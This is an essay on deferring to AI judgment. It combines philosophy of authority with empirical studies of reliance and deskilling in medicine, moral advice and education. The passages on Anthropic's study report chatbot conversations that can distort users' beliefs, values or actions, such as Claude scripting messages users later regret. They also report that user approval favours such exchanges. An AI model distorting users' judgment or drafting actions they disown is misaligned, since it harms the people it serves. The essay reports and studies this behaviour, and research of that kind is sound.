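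In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member wants the marina to run well, and the board presumably knows more about running it than she does, so obeying the ban serves her aim better than deciding for herself.

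Raz held that the ban then replaces the member's own reasons for and against slides. He called this pre-emption. The board should already have weighed those reasons, so a member who weighs them again alongside the ban counts them twice.

He also allowed people to refuse an authority that judges better than they do. His independence condition makes an authority legitimate only where acting well matters more than deciding for oneself. Even if a matchmaking service picked better husbands than most women would, a woman could still insist on choosing her own. Placani objects that people may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves, and so can't tell whether the authority is legitimate.

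Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* applies Raz's account to belief. According to Anne Baril's review, Zagzebski starts from the fact that nobody can check their own eyesight or memory without relying on it, so everyone has to trust their own faculties. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in those too. A person who judges that another's belief is more likely than her own to survive careful reflection should adopt that belief and let it replace her own reasons on the question. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so an accurate diagnostic system should qualify easily.

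Baril doubts that trusting yourself gives you a reason to trust others. If someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself, for example, you gain no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours. This doubt matters less for a diagnostic system, because a doctor can trust the system on its record without thinking that it resembles her.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the main argument for pre-emption the track-record argument, and simple arithmetic shows its force. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about patients correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 18 of these and the doctor in 8. The doctor will be right 80% of the time if she always follows her own view and 90% if she always sides with the system. Any compromise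 will give fewer patients a correct answer than always siding with the system; settling disagreements by tossing a coin, for example, gives 85%.

The calculation changes if she can tell when she is likely to be right in a disagreement. Strict pre-emption would forbid her to use that ability. *Against Deference to Authority* objects similarly to Raz's theory of law, arguing that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can break when they have cause, probably leads to better outcomes than excluding one's own reasons altogether.

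Lange proposes something similar for AI. The doctor should defer by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if she knows something the system probably didn't consider. He thinks this will keep experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. That seems optimistic, because a doctor who follows the rule will defer in nearly every case, and it takes skill to notice the exceptions.

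### Many sound decisions, one bad result

Thomas Smith argues in *The Death of Judgment?* that rational deference has cumulative effects (the essay's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). Applied to the doctor, his argument is that making diagnoses maintains her ability to spot bad recommendations, and she gets slightly less practice each time she accepts the system's diagnosis. The loss from any single case is negligible, and the patient is better off. But after thousands of cases, she may no longer be able to tell when the system is wrong, although the hospital still lists her as the person in control.

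Kant thought people depend on others' judgment because they lack courage. Thomas Smith replies that people come to depend on AI through a series of decisions that were each sound, so urging them to be braver won't end that dependence.

He thinks the danger is greater in institutions that require reasons only from those who depart from a recommendation. Suppose the doctor, like the loan officer, can accept a recommendation with a click. If she overrules the system and is wrong, her written reasons will help the patient's lawyer, whereas if she accepts its diagnosis and is wrong, she will have followed procedure. Small doubts she would once have looked into are no longer worth the trouble. The hospital also records reasons only for disagreeing, so it cannot tell whether a doctor who agreed had checked the diagnosis.

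A follower of Raz could object that staying competent is one of the reasons that apply to the doctor, so she should count it when she asks whether deferring helps her to act well. This is right in principle but doesn't help her much with any particular patient, because deciding one case without the system would put that patient at risk and add almost nothing to her skill. Practice builds skill only over hundreds of cases, and the hospital sets the rules for those. It could have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, though this may lead to slightly worse results, since the clinicians in the study that Bjerre cites did slightly better when the AI went first. Thomas Smith concludes that preserving judgment is a problem of institutional design.

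The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a similar trap for whole societies in a 2026 paper. According to the CFA Institute's summary, widespread use of generative AI can produce "knowledge collapse", an equilibrium where people rely on automated recommendations and don't develop their own understanding.

The weakest point in Thomas Smith's argument is the claim that skill fades, which he puts forward only as a possibility. How much it fades has to be measured, and working with a machine can also improve skill. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, cite research in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. But those players were studying the programs' moves to improve their own play, unlike a doctor who clicks "accept".

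### The hospital's arithmetic

A hospital might never notice the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. An AI system gets 90% of diagnoses right, and a skilled doctor working alone gets 80%. When she reviews the system's diagnoses, she catches half of its errors, so together they get 95% right. After years of deferring to the system, she catches only one error in ten, and together they get 91% right. These figures ignore cases where she overrules a correct diagnosis.

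Out of 1,000 patients, the pair now misdiagnoses 90, whereas the doctor alone would have misdiagnosed 200. As long as the hospital compares only those two numbers, it will see no reason to stop using the system. Restoring her skill would prevent another 40 misdiagnoses, but the hospital will know this only if it tracks how many of the system's errors she catches. If it meanwhile buys a new version that is right 95% of the time, the pair will be right 95.5% of the time. The hospital's results will then look better than ever, even though her contribution has shrunk from five percentage points to half a point.

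The doctor can also lower accuracy by overruling correct diagnoses. If she catches one in ten of the system's errors but overrules 2% of its correct diagnoses, the pair scores 89.2%, slightly below the 90% the system would score alone, and accuracy becomes an argument for removing her.

Thomas Smith also predicts that the benefits of preserving judgment will become harder to measure as machines improve, and a sample-size calculation supports this. With a system that is right 90% of the time, a doctor who catches half its errors brings the pair to 95%, and one who catches a tenth brings it to 91%. A conventional trial needs about 630 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the same doctors bring the pair to 99.5% and 99.1%, and the trial needs about 6,800 cases in each group.

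### Outages, shared errors and the wrong goal

An annual average barely reflects the days when the system is down. Suppose this happens 1% of the time, and that the doctor, now out of practice, gets only 65% of cases right alone. The average drops from 91% to about 90.7%, a change hardly anyone would notice. But during the outages she misdiagnoses 35% of her patients, compared with 20% before her skills declined. Unfamiliar cases can cause similar harm while the system is running. Lange points out that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, so the doctor may get no warning that she needs to rely on her own judgment.

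A second opinion may help a patient less if both hospitals use the same AI system. If two doctors each get 20% of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same patient 4% of the time. But hospitals that share an AI system start with the same errors, and the patient depends on one of the doctors to catch them. The table assumes that the doctors catch errors independently of each other.

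| Arrangement (invented numbers) | One hospital is right | Two hospitals are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80% | 4% |
| AI alone | 90% | 10% |
| AI and a doctor who catches half its errors | 95% | 2.5% |
| AI and a doctor who catches a tenth of its errors | 91% | 8.1% |

Once their doctors have lost their skill, two hospitals that use AI are about twice as likely to miss the same diagnosis as two doctors working without it, even though each hospital is more accurate than either doctor. The 4% figure for the doctors is somewhat too low, because some cases are hard for everyone and doctors learn from the same textbooks. Still, no hospital could detect the shared errors from its own accuracy figures.

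All these percentages are also meaningful only if someone has settled what counts as a right answer. It is reasonable to assume this for a diagnosis, but much less so for a treatment. An 84-year-old woman with cancer may prefer three good months at home to a year in and out of hospital. A system designed to maximise survival will recommend the year, and the hospital will count this as a success if it scores the system by survival. A doctor who still forms her own view of each patient might object that the hospital has chosen the wrong goal, but one who has stopped doing so is less likely to see a problem. The patient can refuse treatment for herself, but she is in a poor position to change the system's goal for everyone else.

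Thomas Smith describes a related danger: before any official exercises judgment, a system that prepares the record can determine which questions come up. Suppose a court's system summarises a tenant's filings and leaves out her complaint that the landlord never gave proper notice. The judge decides the remaining dispute correctly, and anyone who checks his decision against the summary will find no error.

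The tenant may have a complaint even if the summary was perfect. Thomas Smith distinguishes people who decide their own affairs from officials who decide for others. Someone managing her own life can weigh how much she values taking part in a decision, much as Raz's independence condition allows. Thomas Smith argues that when an official decides for others, the person affected has a claim to a decision by someone who must answer for it. A judge may therefore use a machine's analysis, but must adopt it as his own and not merely sign it.

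This explains why a more accurate machine doesn't automatically replace the judge. But if the claim belongs to the tenant, perhaps she can waive it, and a tenant facing eviction might well prefer the more accurate machine. It's also unclear how anyone could tell whether a judge has adopted the machine's analysis as his own or merely signed it, since after ten years of deference he might sincerely agree with every analysis he receives.

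### Are moral questions different?

It is normal to take a friend's word that animals can suffer. Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that it seems much odder to ask the same friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply believe the answer. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* calls philosophers "pessimists" if they think there is a real difference between the two cases and "optimists" if they don't.

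Hills bases her own pessimism on the importance of moral understanding. To understand why an action is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words and work out the answer in similar cases. These abilities take practice, and she doesn't gain them by being told the answer. Understanding also affects an action's moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

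Another objection concerns sincerity. Zagzebski argues that she can trust what people say because she naturally tells the truth and others are basically like her. A language model is not like its user in this way. Her argument might still allow the model to be an authority in the way a thermometer is, but it gives no reason to trust the model's word as one would a person's. Human advisers can also be insincere, and Wiland notes in *Moral advice and joint agency* that some have their own agenda. A company that sells a chatbot may have one too.

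Answerability matters in private life as well as in court. A manager who dismisses someone because a chatbot recommended it is answerable for the decision only in the thin sense that the flatmate was answerable for his essay. The manager has also given the employee no reason she can dispute.

Optimists reply that people often do take moral advice, and are right to. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women tell him that certain men are sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues that relying on others is no more problematic in moral matters than elsewhere. On her view, as Hills reports it, the troubling examples have other problems. The person asking may be ignorant of something basic or seem to be trying to avoid responsibility, or the question may be so controversial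 that no one is a reliable guide.

The optimists have the stronger argument about single questions. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that the value of understanding does not show that people should refuse moral testimony. Hills herself accepts that some people do better by finding someone who can tell them what to do. But Peter takes advice about something he is bad at and presumably makes up his own mind about much else, so his case gives little support to asking a chatbot about every moral question.

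In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that all the main pessimist accounts fail, including those based on understanding and autonomy. Fileva instead bases a moderate pessimism on collective moral governance. Roughly, people who defer contribute less to the moral life of their community. This concern applies particularly well to AI, because Peter can question the women he relies on, and they may change their minds as a result, whereas nobody else learns anything when a person accepts a chatbot's verdict in private.

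It is also hard to show that a machine judges moral questions better than a person does. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but no comparable test exists for whether to report a colleague. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites research in which language models' moral advice was rated as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Those ratings show that readers like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is right. Hills notes that doubts about reliability apply equally to one's own moral judgment, so they don't automatically favour thinking for oneself. But they do mean that nobody can say a moral adviser is right, for example, 90% of the time, and the track-record argument needs such a figure.

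One way around these difficulties is for people to assess a machine's reasons themselves instead of trusting its conclusions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of a man who knows that it is raining. He can tell his friend so, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. Once she has looked, it doesn't matter whether he is reliable or even sincere. They therefore favour AI advisers that question users over ones that issue verdicts. They argue that people who only follow verdicts will be no better at making moral decisions when the adviser is unavailable.

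Landes, Francis and Everett tested whether people use a chatbot's advice in this way. In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. Each participant read advice in favour of either the selfish or the generous option, all of it written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a PhD instead of ChatGPT made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

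In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give some participants useless answers. When one participant asked how to deal with idle teammates, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. The chatbot then advised participants on a dilemma about selling a laptop or a used car, and the quality of its earlier answers had no detectable effect on how far they followed this advice. Raz and Zagzebski defended deference to a source that one has good grounds to consider the better judge, but the participants who had received useless answers had good grounds to consider the chatbot a worse one.

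They might have been judging the new advice on its merits, as Landes, Voinea and Uszkai would want. The third experiment counts against this reading, because advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Only patently absurd reasons seemed to put people off. Participants had no money or real family relationships at stake, and people may take more care over their own dilemmas. If they don't, a chatbot that explains its advice well will prompt little more thought than one that only gives an answer.

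## Do people judge less well after relying on AI?

Thomas Smith's argument depends on the prediction that a doctor who keeps accepting a machine's diagnoses will gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. To test this, researchers have to distinguish lost judgment from overreliance, which is much easier to observe. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis has relied on the machine too much, but she has lost judgment only if she now does worse without it than she did before she started using it. An experimenter can measure reliance in an hour, but measuring lost judgment requires testing people before they use AI and again, unaided, some time afterwards, which few studies do.

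### Asking a chatbot what to say

The best evidence on what people hand over to chatbots comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 to find out how often such conversations might disempower someone. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions are out of line with those values.

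The paper's example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort his values by pressuring him to rank economic needs above wildlife when those aren't his real priorities. Or it might distort his actions by drafting a public comment that misstates his position, which he submits because he is short of time.

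Losing a skill counts as disempowerment on this definition only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. The man who submits the wrong comment may still be able to write the right one. The study is therefore about what happens in conversations, and it can't show whether anyone's judgment got worse.

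A transcript rarely reveals what a user values, so the researchers mostly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, values or actions. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on three scales from none to severe. On the action scale, asking "should I send this now?" is mild. Regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. A summary by Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

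| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The moderate cases are more relevant to delegating judgment than the severe ones, whose rarity Anthropic's summary emphasises. They include people who regularly treat Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong or keep asking it what to do. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues imagine, nearly 900,000 would carry a moderate potential for distorted actions at the rate in the table. The averages also include many programming conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in below 1% of conversations about software development, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.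 The latter figure is nearer 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary.

The most common way Claude might distort someone's actions was by writing complete scripts for them. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in a single conversation for the next message to send a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). They appeared to send what it wrote with little or no change. Others used Claude the same way for breakups, job interviews and legal documents.

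Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 1 conversation in 5,600 that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, the person had sent a message that Claude drafted, regretted it, and come back to complain with remarks like "it wasn't me". The transcripts can't confirm that a message was sent, even when a user promises to send it. The true number is probably higher, though, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. But asking for a script doesn't always mean giving up one's judgment. A shy man may know what he wants to tell his sister and need help only with the words.

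The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" would count as within one level whether the human chose "mild" or "severe". Errors also matter more when a category is rare. If the model wrongly flagged four conversations in every 10,000 as severe cases of distorted belief, those mistakes would account for about half the reported rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise and expect them to vary between chatbots.

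In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above it where they had apparently come to believe something false. People with a new false belief usually don't know that anything has gone wrong, unlike people who regret a message they sent. These ratings matter because companies use human preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test one model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are better, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

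Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unknown. Anthropic's release of new models in May would not alone explain the rise, which continued over several months. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The rise may also be partly an artifact of which conversations users rated. As the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, leaving personal ones as a larger share of the sample.

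### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Chat logs don't show whether the advice was good. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance when the AI will be right, so they can measure automation bias directly. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

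In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them had no AI. The rest could open a chatbot whenever they liked, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, stated with confidence, to others.

People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people without AI (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces both intuition and deliberation.

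The participants' behaviour was less foolish than the name implies. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people whose chatbot was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people who had none. On these figures, they would have done as well as people without a chatbot if it had been right only about 36% of the time. Most people have also found that chatbots can do simple arithmetic, and the participants had no way of knowing that someone had set this one up to give wrong answers. If it can be reasonable to follow a more reliable judge, as Raz thought, then it was reasonable for them to rely on the chatbot, given what they knew.

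The 80% figure also overstates how far the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make on these puzzles anyway. Someone who decided that the ball costs 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, even though she had made the mistake on her own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

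Two further experiments tested the effects of time pressure and of rewards combined with feedback. In the first, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those with the time limit who used the chatbot more than once got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. In the second, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they got 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same rewards got 64.2% right when they had no chatbot. Because the rewards and feedback were given together, it's unclear whether participants rejected more wrong advice because they were trying harder or because they had noticed that the chatbot was unreliable.

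Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more made more errors by following it, while those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a short intelligence test, made fewer such errors.

The number puzzles are too narrow to support the claim Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes to managers, that the research shows a third mode of human thought as influential today as intuition and deliberation. Arithmetic settles each puzzle, so none requires judgment in the sense of deciding where no rule applies. In experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, people followed a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas even after it had given them useless answers, which suggests that the habit extends beyond such puzzles. Neither team tested whether participants reasoned any worse the following week.

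### The Polish colonoscopies

Most writers looking for evidence that using AI might damage a skill cite a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

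In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopies, in a trial where the appointment date determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

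The trial assigned AI by date, which allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI in the same months. But the deskilling result compares the same doctors at two different times, so anything else that changed in between could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find.

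Statisticians can adjust for such differences if someone has recorded them. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and AI exposure was still associated with lower detection. But they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

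Another figure in their paper complicates the deskilling explanation. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could make up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But detection would also have fallen, with or without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

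Other details also raise doubts. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, and an exceptional three months is often followed by more ordinary ones even without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

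Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because detection fell at all four centres and doctors plausibly look less hard once they are used to AI help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they merely expected AI support. These findings suggest that the Polish doctors may have kept their ability but paid less attention. If so, the effect could appear and reverse quickly.

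### Taking the AI away again

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

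| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors showed a detectable change from their performance before AI, after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. Of the six experienced doctors, three did somewhat worse than before and three did somewhat better.

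Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that their Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors performed the unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be temporary.

Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, so they had little chance to lose skill by using it. The AI made no detectable difference to their results while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI, so they are the better test, but they were also still learning. Their last phase came an average of nearly 17 months after their first, and the practice in between should have improved their detection, which could have hidden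 a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, which makes their individual results unreliable.

The study was also too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much less than the fall in Poland. A Japanese team, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience in three years. None of the three studies had a comparison group of similar doctors working without AI over the same months, so none can separate the effect of AI from the effect of time.

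### People who do better, or feel that they do

AI may help people judge much better while they use it, even if they judge less well afterwards. In the randomised trial of 70 clinicians that Bjerre cites, a second opinion from AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, this trial assigned clinicians at random, so those with AI are unlikely to have done better merely because they were better clinicians.

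The trial doesn't contradict Shaw and Nave, whose participants also did much better when the chatbot was right. The 82% average includes both cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and a hospital cares about the total. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, who could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle at all, the clinicians who got a second opinion had to reach a diagnosis first. Committing to an answer beforehand might make people more likely to notice a bad suggestion, but the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored higher, which is some evidence that committing beforehand didn't help much in this trial.

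Many people who use AI every day feel that it has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them in person, watched them at home or at work, and interviewed them again later. Some of the researchers work at Google, which makes its own chatbot. The most common experience among participants was a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to take meaningful action and shape the world around them.

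Koh, a parent in Singapore, knew nothing about support services for his autistic son and didn't know what to ask. After learning about them from a chatbot, he felt able to judge whether the clinicians were any good. Using AI gave him more knowledge to judge with and made him less deferential to human experts. Rhonda, an American business owner, credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She kept using it even after it failed to deliver a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting.

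The study by Beacock and colleagues measured people's feelings rather than their ability, which is a weakness. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a chatbot also felt more confident, and their confidence did not fall detectably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and warn that feeling more agency may not bring lasting ability. They also recruited people who already used chatbots every day. Anyone who had tried one and felt diminished by it had probably stopped, so the sample would not include them.

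Some participants had doubts about relying on AI. Travis, an American who used it for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". Others worried that they would become dependent. They kept using AI anyway because the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks.

Rhonda's feelings are still evidence of whether she is living more as she wants to, and she knows more about that than a researcher with a reasoning test. Sharma and colleagues' definition also depends on people's own values, and they treat a user's regret as a sign of harm. It would be inconsistent to accept that regret as evidence but dismiss users who are glad they followed a chatbot.

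The two studies also describe rather similar people. Beacock and colleagues found that participants with unpredictable lives and little support used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who worked several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called a chatbot her adviser, nutritionist and personal trainer. In the Claude conversations, users in distress were more likely than others to have exchanges with disempowering potential. People with nobody else to ask may stand to gain or lose the most from using a chatbot, but neither study followed them long enough to show which happened.

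### Skills that students never acquire

Doctors in their fifties learned their trade before AI, but a student who uses it from the start may never acquire the skill. She would then have no earlier performance to measure against, so researchers have to compare her with students who learned without AI. Two randomised trials made this comparison in 2026 and reached opposite results.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of using a tutor based on Gemini, Google's chatbot, raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress, and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026) covers courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons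 between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why their results differ. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions and decided when pupils used the tutor and for what. University students with access to a tutor can more easily use it to get through an assignment, as the flatmate did with his essay on juries. This would fit Mudd's claim that people acquire a capacity by exercising it. But the countries, ages and subjects also differ, and a maths score doesn't measure the same thing as a final grade. The company that built the Gemini tutor also published the favourable result.

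In a third trial, pupils seldom opened the AI tutor they were given. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports on 18 middle schools in Tennessee where pupils had Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. They made small gains, similar to those from the service without the tutor.

The stronger pupils gained most in the Sierra Leone trial, so even there the tutor may widen the gap between those who can already work independently and those who can't. None of the trials tested judgment in the strict sense. They tested maths and course material, which are among the things a person needs to judge well, but a pupil can learn to solve equations without learning to decide how to handle a problem with a friend.

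### Which studies could detect a lasting loss?

To measure a lasting loss of judgment, a study has to test people without AI after they have used it for a while, and compare their judgment with what it would have been if they had never used it. Most of the designs meet no more than one of these conditions.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations of different kinds | How often people hand over decisions |
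| Shaw and Nave | AI right, AI wrong, no AI | Reliance in the moment |
| Trial of 70 clinicians | With AI, without AI | Accuracy in the moment |
| Beacock and colleagues | Users' accounts of themselves | Perceived agency |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided work before AI and during its use | Skill while people still use AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Unaided work before AI and after its removal | Lasting skill, mixed with the effect of time |
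| Tutoring trials | Students with and without a tutor | How much students learned |

Only the Norwegian study tested for a lasting loss of skill in people who already had it. It found none, but it included only a small group of doctors and had no comparison group. The tutoring trials had proper comparison groups, but they tested skills that students were still learning. The evidence that people follow a machine's wrong answers while using it is much stronger than the evidence that they do worse once it is taken away.

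Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. With the detection rates they reported, a trial would need roughly 825 unaided examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in detection. They had nearly that many. But such a trial would measure doctors' skill, so one with 19 doctors is small however many patients they see, and a convincing one would need many more doctors.

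Such a trial would still test how well people spot growths on a screen, where a laboratory can confirm who was right. For decisions like the baker's loan or the padded expenses, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as judging well. They could ask people to give their reasons and test whether those people notice a missing fact, such as the roadworks outside the baker's shop, before and after a year of taking a machine's advice. Researchers would have to take the first measurement before people start using AI, and each year there are fewer loan officers, doctors and students who haven't used it.

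## Has AI changed how people see themselves?

A doctor can keep all her skill and still come to think of herself as someone who checks a machine's work. Tests of her unaided performance would not detect that change. Psychologists have looked for such changes by asking people what makes someone human and by observing how people judge others after seeing a lifelike machine. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that many mathematicians had hoped to solve themselves, and mathematicians argued in public about what was left for them to be proud of.

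### Human nature after an article about AI

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin ran five studies with a total of 5,111 participants to test whether news about AI changes people's idea of human nature. In the first, they sorted 20 human attributes into "shared" and "distinctive" by asking participants how capable humans and AI are of each. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on shared attributes, such as using logic or language, and much higher on distinctive ones, such as having a personality or beliefs.

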